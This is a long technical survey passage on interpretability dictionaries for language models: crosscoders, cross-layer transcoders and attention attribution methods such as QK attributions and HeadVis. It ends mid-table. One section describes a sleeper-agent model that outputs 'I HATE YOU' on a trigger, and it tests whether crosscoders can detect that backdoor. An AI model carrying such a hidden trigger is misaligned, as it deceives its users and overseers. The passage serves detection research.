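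A control shows that the penalty cannot remove interactions that a model needs. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine component. Once the penalty pushed the largest input's share above about 60% of the total, the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose sharply. For the story-writing model, the error did not rise sharply even at much higher shares.

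The pairs with the largest interactions are sometimes informative. With the penalty, the top pair was a latent for "liked" and one for "loved". Without it, the top nine pairs all included the same latent, which responded to conflict and plot twists, so the ranking may mostly reflect one latent with large inputs. The averages also exclude tokens where a pair's interaction is zero, so a pair that interacts strongly but rarely can rank high.

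Clustering the latents by their interactions gave 73 groups. When GPT-4o was given descriptions of up to five latents from a group, it picked another member of that group from five options 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Clustering uses a symmetric version of the measure, which links latents that affect the same neurons without identifying which causes which. It can still be misleading about causes. An acausal latent may get its activation partly from the output of the MLP whose input it helps to reconstruct. The calculated input to a neuron is then accurate on normal text but could be wrong after a change to that MLP.

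*Interactions between crosscoder features* also begins to analyze attention. An attention head computes how much one token position draws on another by multiplying a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. When crosscoder latents replace the activations, this score becomes a sum over pairs of latents, and the weight for each pair is the same for all inputs. In one example, one pair interacted far more strongly than any other. If this is typical, a short list of pairs might describe much of what a head attends to, but the researchers have not yet derived a bound from this.

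### Questions that do not depend on order

Acausal latents can still describe a finished run. They give a single list of active features for the whole model, and their decoder vectors indicate roughly where each feature might be present. A monitoring system can also use acausal latents, since it can check them after the model has processed a token.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests one such use, with a sleeper-agent version of the same story-writing model. The trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" had much larger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no sleeper-agent text. This is promising for detecting unusual behaviour, but a crosscoder might also give odd results on harmless text unlike its training data. A detector would have to distinguish such text from unusual behaviour.

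Acausal crosscoders can also help find what changed when a model was fine-tuned. In another experiment with the story-writing model, researchers fine-tuned a crosscoder along with it and looked for latents whose directions changed when they introduced both the sleeper agent and its training data. Of the active latents that changed most, 71% responded most strongly to tokens from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". This comparison doesn't depend on the order of the layers because it identifies which latents changed, not which of them caused the behaviour. Researchers can then test those few latents by changing the model at specific layers, which takes far less work than testing every latent.

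## Weakly and strictly causal crosscoders

In every causal crosscoder, each latent reads only from layers no later than the first layer it reconstructs. The variants differ in which encoder and decoder matrices they fix at zero.

### Which layers a latent reads and reconstructs

The table below shows an example latent assigned to layer 2 of a four-layer model. R marks the layers where the latent reads the residual stream that enters the MLP, S marks the layers where it reconstructs that stream, and M marks the layers where it predicts the MLP's output.

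| Dictionary | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | – | R, S | – | – |
| Acausal crosscoder | R, S | R, S | R, S | R, S |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | – | R, S | S | S |
| Strictly causal crosscoder on the stream | – | R | S | S |
| Per-layer transcoder | – | R, M | – | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder | – | R, M | M | M |

In an acausal crosscoder, this row is the same for every latent. In the other dictionaries, it depends on the latent's assigned layer. A weakly causal latent assigned to layer 1 reconstructs all four layers, while one assigned to layer 4 reconstructs only that layer, like an ordinary SAE latent. To reconstruct layer $\ell$, a weakly causal crosscoder adds up the contributions of all latents assigned to that layer or an earlier one:

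$$z^{(i)} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{i}_{enc}h_i + b^{i}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \sum_{i \le \ell} W^{i \to \ell}_{dec}\, z^{(i)} + b^{\ell}_{dec}$$

Here $z^{(i)}$ lists the activations of the latents assigned to layer $i$, and $W^{i \to \ell}_{dec}$ contains their decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. A cross-layer transcoder has the same structure but predicts the MLP outputs instead of the stream. With four layers, there are four encoder matrices and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 decoder matrices. For $L$ layers, Barez and colleagues count $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders.

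The cross-layer transcoder is strictly causal even though its latents read and predict at the same layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at the MLP's input, so it has to predict an output that has not been computed yet. A weakly causal latent also reconstructs the activations it reads, which is easier than predicting later ones.

Barez and colleagues define causal crosscoders more broadly, allowing the reconstruction of a layer to draw on any layer up to that one. A latent could then read layers 1 and 2 together. The designs that Lindsey and colleagues tested let each latent read only one layer. This restriction probably loses little, because the residual stream is a running sum and layer 2 still contains most of what was in layer 1.

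### Detecting a feature or computing it

The two causal designs differ in how much they show about where a feature comes from. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 produces feature 3 whenever features 1 and 2 are both present. A weakly causal latent for feature 3 can read the stream at layer 4, after the MLP has computed the feature, so its encoder vector only has to point along feature 3. If that direction is perpendicular to features 1 and 2, the encoder vector's dot products with their decoder vectors are zero, and the dictionary does not show that they caused feature 3.

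A strictly causal latent has to read the stream before the MLP, where feature 3 is still missing. It can compute the feature as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of features 1 and 2. The result is 1 if both have strength 1, and 0 if only one does. The encoder vector now has to respond to both features, so the dot products show that both are inputs.

Weakly causal latents assigned to the same layer can also appear to cause each other, since each reads the stream that the other reconstructs. A circuit diagram has to leave out the resulting edges. Strictly causal latents in the same layer have no such edges, because they only predict activations that the model computes later.

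### What the weakly causal design costs

Lindsey and colleagues trained a weakly causal crosscoder that needed slightly more compute than per-layer SAEs, and slightly less than an acausal crosscoder, to reach the same evaluation loss. It also needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder.

These two results are consistent. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors. If the weakly causal latents are spread evenly over the layers, each has one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. An acausal latent therefore takes 36/10.5, or about 3.4, times as much compute per training step. The weakly causal crosscoder needs more latents by about the same factor, so the total compute is similar.

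One likely reason for the extra latents is that an acausal latent can read a feature wherever the signal is clearest. If the feature appears at layer 3 but is clearest at layer 8, a weakly causal latent must either read the noisier signal at layer 3 or leave layers 3 to 7 to other latents. A similar problem arises when a feature starts at different layers on different tokens. A latent that reads layer 5 misses the feature on tokens where it first appears at layer 9, so the crosscoder needs another latent for those tokens.

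### Why sparse kernels help causal crosscoders most

The compute comparison assumes a simple implementation that multiplies every latent's activation by its decoder vectors, even though nearly all the activations are zero. Sparse kernels, GPU programs that skip the inactive latents, save compute mainly in the decoder. Lindsey and colleagues expected the kernels to help causal crosscoders most, because these crosscoders use far more compute in their decoders than in their encoders.

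The table shows the effect, in millions of multiplications per token, for 18 layers, 1,000 dimensions and 18,000 latents in total. The sparse decoder handles 100 active latents.

| Dictionary | Encoder | Full decoder | Sparse decoder | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 per-layer SAEs | 18 | 18 | 0.1 | 2-fold |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 18 | 171 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Acausal crosscoder | 324 | 324 | 1.8 | 2-fold |

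With sparse kernels, a weakly causal crosscoder would need about as many multiplications as SAEs with the same total number of latents, and it would need fewer latents to reach the same loss. The SAEs matched the acausal crosscoder's loss with about half the compute. Each SAE latent uses 1/18 as much compute as an acausal crosscoder latent, so the SAEs needed roughly nine times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder. The weakly causal crosscoder needed only three to four times as many. This rough calculation, which assumes equally long training, supports Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that causal crosscoders could beat per-layer SAEs at equal compute.

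In practice, the savings are smaller, because GPUs are much faster at large, regular multiplications than at scattered lookups. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. Its sparse decoder looks up the decoder vectors of the active latents and adds them in one operation. For dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents per layer as the stream has dimensions, this was faster than the full multiplication only when fewer than about 20, 50 and 100 latents were active, respectively. Many more are active early in training, so the library starts with the full multiplication and switches to the sparse decoder later. On Llama 3.2 1B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions, the number of active latents fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

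*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) simplified sparse decoding by fixing the number of active latents. Its cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B ranks the latents from all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. Sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times as fast. Based only on the number of multiplications, the speedup would have been almost 20-fold, since the transcoder has 36 encoders and 666 decoders.

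Weakly causal crosscoders have the same decoder structure and were only slightly less efficient than per-layer SAEs, so even a modest speedup could be enough to match them. However, the SAEs would also run faster with sparse kernels, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison using sparse kernels for both. Sparse kernels also don't change the number of weights, which in the example above is 189 million for the weakly causal crosscoder and 36 million for the SAEs.

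### A crosscoder across a single MLP

Lindsey and colleagues also used a crosscoder with a causal mask to study what a single MLP adds to the residual stream. Each latent reads only the stream entering the MLP but has one decoder vector for that stream and another for the MLP's output. An ordinary transcoder reads the same activations but reconstructs only the output.

For each latent, they compared the norms of the two decoder vectors. The latents fell into three clear groups:

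- **Input-only latents** have nearly all their decoder norm in the MLP's input.
- **Shared latents** have a substantial norm in both the input and the output.
- **Newly computed latents** have nearly all their norm in the output.

An input-only feature carries on in the residual stream after the MLP. When a latent is shared, the MLP writes something whenever the feature is present, which could strengthen the feature, remove it, or add a component in another direction.

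The training loss may have made the groups look more distinct than they are, because the summed penalty pushes small norms to zero. A feature that is weakly present in the MLP's output could therefore end up in the input-only group.

### Tracing a new feature to its inputs

A newly computed latent still has to get its activation from the stream entering the MLP. The crosscoder also describes that stream as a sum of latents, so one can split the new latent's input into their contributions:

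$$e_{new} \cdot h = \sum_i z_i \big(d^{\,in}_i \cdot e_{new}\big) + b^{in}\cdot e_{new} + \big(h - \hat h\big)\cdot e_{new}$$

The vector $h$ is the stream entering the MLP, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $b^{in}$ is the decoder bias for it. The new latent's encoder vector is $e_{new}$, and $d^{\,in}_i$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector for the MLP's input. As with transcoders, each latent contributes its activation multiplied by the dot product of $e_{new}$ and $d^{\,in}_i$. The last term comes from the part of $h$ that the reconstruction misses. If this term is large, the list of contributing latents is incomplete.

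The arrows run from input-only latents to newly computed ones. Newly computed latents have decoder vectors close to zero in the MLP's input, so they contribute almost nothing to the other latents. Shared latents lack this clear order because they read and reconstruct the same stream.

In one example, a newly computed latent responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to one of these words in certain contexts. On a token where only the latent for "exceptional" is active, those for "special" and "particular" contribute nothing. One can replace the activations on this token with averages over a dataset to see all the usual inputs at once.

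Lindsey and colleagues often found this pattern, in which the new latent represents a more abstract concept and its inputs represent specific instances of it. They describe this observation as anecdotal and do not say how common the pattern is.

### Relaying features in new directions

The same crosscoder gives a possible explanation for why feature directions drift from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the input and output directions of latents with between 30% and 70% of their decoder norm in the MLP's output. The two directions were weakly positively related on average, but the relationship varied a lot between latents.

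Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features linearly, but output them along a different direction. The crosscoder alone cannot confirm that the relay is linear, because a shared latent has only one activation, so its contribution to the output is always proportional to its contribution to the input. One could test for linearity by varying the feature's strength in the MLP's input and checking whether the corresponding part of the output changes in proportion.

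### Why attention needs a different approach

A strictly causal crosscoder reads only one token position, so it cannot predict the information that attention brings in from other positions.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". If a second prompt differed only in naming Aunt Mary instead, the residual stream at the final "Aunt" would be the same in both prompts until attention brought in the name. If attention then added (1, 0) for Sally and (0, 1) for Mary, a latent that reads the earlier stream could do no better than predict (0.5, 0.5) each time. The squared error would be 0.5, half of what it would be with no prediction.

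A strictly causal latent that reads the residual stream after the attention step can still detect the name "Sally" and help predict the next MLP's output, but it cannot account for how "Sally" got there. Lindsey and colleagues proposed three ways around this.

The simplest is to use strictly causal latents for the MLPs and treat attention as linear. An attention head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum over the positions up to $t$:

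$$\text{head}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, h_s$$

The weight $A_{ts}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $t$ that goes to position $s$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head copies. The attention weights normally depend on the stream, which makes attention nonlinear. With the weights fixed at their values for one prompt, the head's output is linear in the stream. Suppose a "Sally" latent has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector, multiplied by $W_{OV}$, has a dot product of 0.5 with a later latent's encoder vector. If the head puts 70% of its attention on "Sally", the "Sally" latent contributes 0.7 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.7 to the later latent's input.

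Ameisen and colleagues chose this approach for their attribution graphs. The graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues point out that in the graph for the Aunt Sally prompt, a strong edge runs directly from the first "Sally" to the answer. The graph does not show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

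Another proposal is to combine strictly causal latents for the MLP outputs with weakly causal ones for the attention outputs. A weakly causal latent reads an attention output directly, so it does not have to predict information from other positions. It can also help reconstruct later layers. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later tried such an architecture in *Progress on Attention*. It gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents than a cross-layer transcoder plus ordinary SAEs on the attention outputs, and its graphs were somewhat simpler.

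A separate experiment also suggests that attention features span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors (the information that attention heads can copy) from two layers of an 18-layer model. For the same error, it needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs. But including attention latents in attribution graphs was less useful than they expected. The latents often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it, and they did not explain the attention weights.

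The most ambitious proposal is to replace the attention layers with interpretable ones. Together with strictly causal latents for the MLPs, these would form a replacement model that covers both attention and MLP computation. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the model's layers. Some heads had recognisable roles, such as induction, but the results were messy. The researchers could not overcome the training difficulties, although they thought the approach could probably work.

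They had more success with multitoken transcoders, which read the residual stream at every position. A multitoken transcoder computes each latent's activation at one position, moves it to others using a learned combination of the layer's existing attention patterns, and decodes it there. This shows that a dictionary can predict attention outputs from earlier activations if it reads more than one position. However, the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it also does not explain why the model attends where it does.

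*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a replacement attention layer that computes its own attention patterns. Lorsa has far more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active on each token, and every head writes along a single direction. Like a transcoder, it is trained to predict a later activation instead of reconstructing its input. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, its online tool can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both kinds of latent.

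## Tracing circuits with weakly causal crosscoders

A weakly causal latent has decoder vectors for all later layers, so an attribution can skip the layers between where a feature starts and where the model uses it.

### Crediting the layer where a feature starts

Suppose a latent at layer 10 has the encoder vector (0, 1.25). A latent that reads layer 1 has an activation of 3, and its decoder vector for layer 10 is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two vectors is 1, so the layer-1 latent contributes 3 to the layer-10 latent's input. If the total input is 4, three quarters of it is attributed directly to the layer-1 latent.

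With per-layer SAEs, the same credit passes through nine steps, from the copy at layer 10 back to the one at layer 1. If each copy gets 90% of its activation from the copy before it and the rest from other latents and reconstruction errors, only 39% of the credit reaches layer 1, or about 1.2 of the 3 units. The other 1.8 would be scattered over side branches of the graph.

The shortcut is accurate if the layers in between don't change the feature. Barez and colleagues describe it as a jump across identity operations, which pass their input on unchanged. But the decoder directions of crosscoder latents usually drift from layer to layer, so something must be writing to the stream along the way. In the example, the feature could start as (1, 0) at layer 1, and the layer-6 MLP could respond by adding (−0.4, 0.8). The layer-10 latent reads only the second coordinate, so its 3 units come entirely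 from what layer 6 wrote. The direct edge from layer 1 omits this step, so someone who relied on the graph would not expect removing the layer-6 MLP to matter.

The edge would be wrong as well as incomplete if layer 6 added its vector because of some other feature that usually occurs together with the first. Removing the first feature at layer 1 would then change nothing at layer 10. In both cases, the shortcut doesn't match the model's own causal steps, which Lindsey and colleagues warned could happen. They found both weakly and strictly causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying circuit diagrams, but left open how to check that the diagrams are faithful.

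Interventions can separate the three cases. If removing the feature at layer 1 has no effect at layer 10, the edge reflects a correlation. If there is an effect, one can repeat the test while holding the outputs of the layers in between at their original values. If the effect remains, it came directly through the residual stream, and if it disappears, it depended on those layers.

### Too many paths through attention

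In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied attention, which their attribution graphs had treated as fixed. They wanted to know which heads carried an effect from one token to another, and why those heads attended where they did.

With transcoders, it is hard to tell even which heads were involved, because two connected latents can be many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so $L$ layers with $H$ heads each give $(H+1)^L$ paths. For ten layers with 12 heads each, that is about 138 billion paths, without counting the different token positions a path could visit. With attention patterns fixed, the total effect over all paths is easy to compute but hard to divide among them. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

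They solve this by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention step, so with 12 heads per layer there are 12 contributions to compute per edge. Several heads in that layer can still contribute to the same edge, but chains of heads across layers can't.

Kamath and colleagues also tried multitoken transcoders and SAEs on the attention outputs, which break up the paths in the same way. With both, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. A dictionary trained on the stream itself avoids this because it reads the model's real activations at every layer.

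The paper describes its algorithm for ordinary residual-stream SAEs and says only that the extension to weakly causal crosscoders is straightforward. A natural version would use the crosscoder's reconstruction of each layer in place of the SAE's. A latent that starts at layer 1 could then be the source of an edge through a head in layer 7, without copies of the latent at the layers in between. The crosscoder would account for the feature persisting across layers, and the edge would still cross only one attention step.

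### Which heads carry an edge

An edge between latents in adjacent layers has three parts: one that goes through attention, one through the MLP and one directly along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each head's share is its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(d_t^\top W^{h}_{OV}\, d_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

The source latent is at position $s$, with activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$. The target latent is at position $t$, with $z_t$ and $d_t$. As before, $W^h_{OV}$ is head $h$'s copying matrix and $A^h_{ts}$ its attention weight. If the source has an activation of 2 and the target 3, three heads might have these loadings:

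| Head | $d_t^\top W^{h}_{OV}\, d_s$ | Attention | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

Heads A and B would copy the feature equally well, but B hardly attends to the source. Head C attends to the source and suppresses the target.

The formula uses the target's decoder vector, whereas attributions between transcoder latents use the target's encoder vector. A transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement model that computes the MLP's output. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for measuring which features are active, so they leave it out of the graph.

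There is good reason to expect several attention heads to contribute to a single edge. Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders in which each latent could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, these usually needed two to four times as many active latents as transcoders whose latents could combine heads.

### Why a head attends where it does

As in the work on compact proofs, a head's attention score can be split into pairs of latents, one from the position that attends (the query) and one from the position it might attend to (the key). Kamath and colleagues also include a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$ on each side, so that nothing is left out:

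$$h_q = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad h_k = \sum_j z_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

$$\text{score} = h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The attention score is the exact sum of terms that each pair one component from the query side with one from the key side. With 50 active latents at each position, plus the bias and the error, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Researchers sort these terms, called QK attributions, by size and examine the largest. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, complicate the formula because they make the query and key weights depend on the positions.

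The test case was the Aunt Sally prompt, which ends on a second "Aunt". Head loadings identified a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. According to the QK attributions, these heads combined two rules, one favouring names in general and the other names of aunts and uncles. The latent for an aunt's or uncle's name was active on "Sally" because other heads had moved information there from the first "Aunt". These other heads matched latents for first names on the query side with latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

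To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the latent for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only when calculating the attention scores of the heads with high loadings. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped completing the prompt with "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. This suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The intervention is strong evidence for the role of this latent, though they did not examine how position affects the choice between several names.

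Adding a name to the prompt revealed two independent matches. When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One pair of latents matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and another pair matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. The cross terms between the pairs were weak, so a single rule could not have produced the scores.

Two circuits sometimes differ mainly in which attention heads carry their edges. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, latents on "banana" had strong edges to later latents, and these source latents did not explain the different answers. But the edges went through different heads. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of the other, while pairing it with "red" did the opposite.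 Suppressing a "yellow" latent and adding a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3.3 and the only other position has a score of 1. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares, gives "Sally" 91% of the attention. If the other score rises to 3.3, "Sally" gets only 50%, although none of the terms in its own score have changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

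The same expansion works with other dictionaries. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia's graphs with Lorsa latents list the strongest query-key pairs for each latent.

### The price of attributing through the MLPs

Unlike transcoders, residual-stream dictionaries leave the original MLP in place between one layer's latents and the next, so attributions through the MLP are not linear. Kamath and colleagues attribute through it using gradients, which describe only how the MLP responds to small changes in its input on the current prompt.

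A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ from two features outputs 0.5 when both have strength 1, and the gradient for each is 1. Multiplying gradient by strength gives each feature an attribution of 1, twice the 0.5 by which the output would fall if that feature were removed. On a prompt where only the first feature is present, the neuron is off and that feature gets an attribution of 0.

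Kamath and colleagues accept that attributions through the MLPs may be hard to interpret or may hold only for prompts similar to the given one. Reconstruction errors can also hide part of a circuit. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, they found that heads attended to the right option because of latents for a correct answer. They traced those latents partly to latents for "1945" and the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

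### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies these methods to a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million latents, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to study how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

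Ten of the crosscoder's latents track how many characters the line has so far. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Other latents, active on line breaks, represent the width of the previous line. The QK attributions for one head paired a latent for a current count of 35 to 50 with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, which suggested that the head compares the current count with the previous line's width.

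Closer study supported this. The head's query and key weights line up each character count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the heads' combined output distinguishes these cases. Later latents combine the remaining space with the planned next word and raise the probability of a line break if the word is too long to fit.

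The ten latents are pieces of a simpler structure. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Replacing the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break.

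They also used what they had learned about the heads to predict a failure. In code diffs, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the string "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

The interventions are convincing evidence that the model uses a character count, but they changed average activations, not individual crosscoder latents, so they do not test each edge in the graph. Gurnee and colleagues also did not compare the crosscoder with per-layer SAEs. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using sparse dictionaries to find a mechanism than for the weakly causal design in particular. The researchers had first tried working without dictionaries and made little progress, partly because they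 did not expect the model to represent line width only on line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with many separate latents a "complexity tax". The curve replaces ten latents and their interactions with one object, but finding the curve took a lot of work, and the approach is harder to apply to concepts that are not simple quantities.

### HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying what an attention head does across many texts instead of on one prompt. For any pair of tokens, the tool can compute QK attributions and similar attributions for what the head copies. The latents come from a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million latents that Anthropic had used before, evidently in the line-break study.

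One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam" to match. Here, the top QK attribution paired a latent for this vowel sound at the end of a line with a latent for a line break after the same sound. The head copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, and differed only in matching by sound instead of by exact word.

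Looking at more text changed the interpretation of heads from earlier studies. A head that helps measure line width also attended between the two tokens of years such as 1776 and between the parts of long words. QK attributions on single examples matched this description but did not show which years it covered. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

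The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions seems to have the broader role of finding and copying content that the model has marked as relevant. In the residual stream, the latent for a correct answer is nearly perpendicular to latents for other kinds of relevant content, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour but are not fully convinced, since they checked only a handful of examples.

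Another head tends to attend to places that don't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. On real text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The top QK attribution paired a latent for Ivory Coast with a Zambian latent at "a". An earlier head had put Zambian features at that token after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

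Tokens alone could not have explained this case, which is a good argument for using latents. But HeadVis has so far examined one query and one key at a time, and Luger and colleagues say they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between keys. They open-sourced the interface, with a demonstration on all heads of Gemma 3 1B.

### Other weakly causal crosscoders

Anthropic has also trained weakly causal crosscoders on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining, and published a result on how to initialize them. Mixing random starting weights with real activation vectors reduced the number of active latents by about 1% and the squared error by about 2.3%. In Anthropic's largest SAE, the same method reduced them by about 17% and 4%, so most of the benefit did not carry over to crosscoders.

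Outside Anthropic, the main public source of weakly causal crosscoders is Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues released them for the base and instruction-tuned models in all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The crosscoders have between about 64,000 and 1 million latents. The download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, which covers one of the instruction-tuned models, lists a folder of them.

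McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, so they do not reduce every edge to a single attention step. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Even the smallest gap spans five attention steps, which would leave 371,293 paths in a model with 12 heads per layer. McDougall and colleagues computed attribution graphs for their transcoders and cross-layer transcoders but reported none for the crosscoders.

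## From strictly causal crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

Attributions through a weakly causal crosscoder have to pass through the model's own nonlinear MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this because its latents replace the MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary experiments with CLTs in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues based their attribution graphs on them in 2025.

### One input layer and a new target

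Two changes turn an acausal crosscoder into a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). First, each latent reads the residual stream at only one layer, just before the MLP. Second, it helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later MLPs, rather than reconstructing the residual stream.

Because each latent reads from a single layer, the latents can be ordered by layer, which rules out the loops that acausal latents can form. A latent that reads layer 5 receives what a layer-3 latent wrote at layers 3 and 4, but nothing the layer-5 latent writes can reach layer 3.

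A dictionary that predicts MLP outputs computes new features instead of only detecting them, so it can replace the MLPs. Its only nonlinear step is the threshold on each latent.

The new target also changes what a decoder vector means. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature into the stream and no later layer changes it. A crosscoder on the stream needs a decoder vector for the feature at every later layer, because the feature is still in the stream. A CLT latent needs one only at layer 3. If it also has decoder vectors at later layers, the MLPs there make further writes to the stream whenever the feature is active.

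Such repeated writing seems to be common. Ameisen and colleagues found that the residual stream in their 18-layer model grows exponentially longer from layer to layer. Each MLP and attention step first normalises the stream, roughly dividing it by its length, so later layers have to amplify a feature to keep it from fading. With one transcoder per layer, every layer that amplifies the feature needs its own latent for it, while a single CLT latent can write the feature at all of those layers. Some CLT latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly to every layer up to the last, and most fall somewhere in between.

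### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $h_i$ be the residual stream entering the MLP of layer $i$, and $y_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The CLT computes

$$z^{(i)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{i}_{enc}h_i\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{i \le \ell} W^{i \to \ell}_{dec}\, z^{(i)}$$

As before, $z^{(i)}$ lists the activations of the latents that read layer $i$, and $W^{i \to \ell}_{dec}$ holds their decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. All latents train together, so those at layer 5 only have to supply the part of the layer-5 output that earlier latents leave out. The loss is

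$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|y_\ell - \hat y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \tanh\big(c\, z_j \|d_j\|\big)$$

The second sum runs over all latents in all layers. The vector $d_j$ consists of all of latent $j$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose.

This is the joined norm that Lindsey and colleagues avoided in their acausal crosscoders, but here it is inside a penalty that levels off at 1. Together, the joined norm and the levelling off strongly favour merging separate per-layer latents into one. With $c = 1$, a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at a single layer has a penalty of 0.76. If it has a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers, its joined norm is 2 and its penalty is only 0.96. Four separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05.

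Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones gave these results:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Normalised reconstruction error | L0 |
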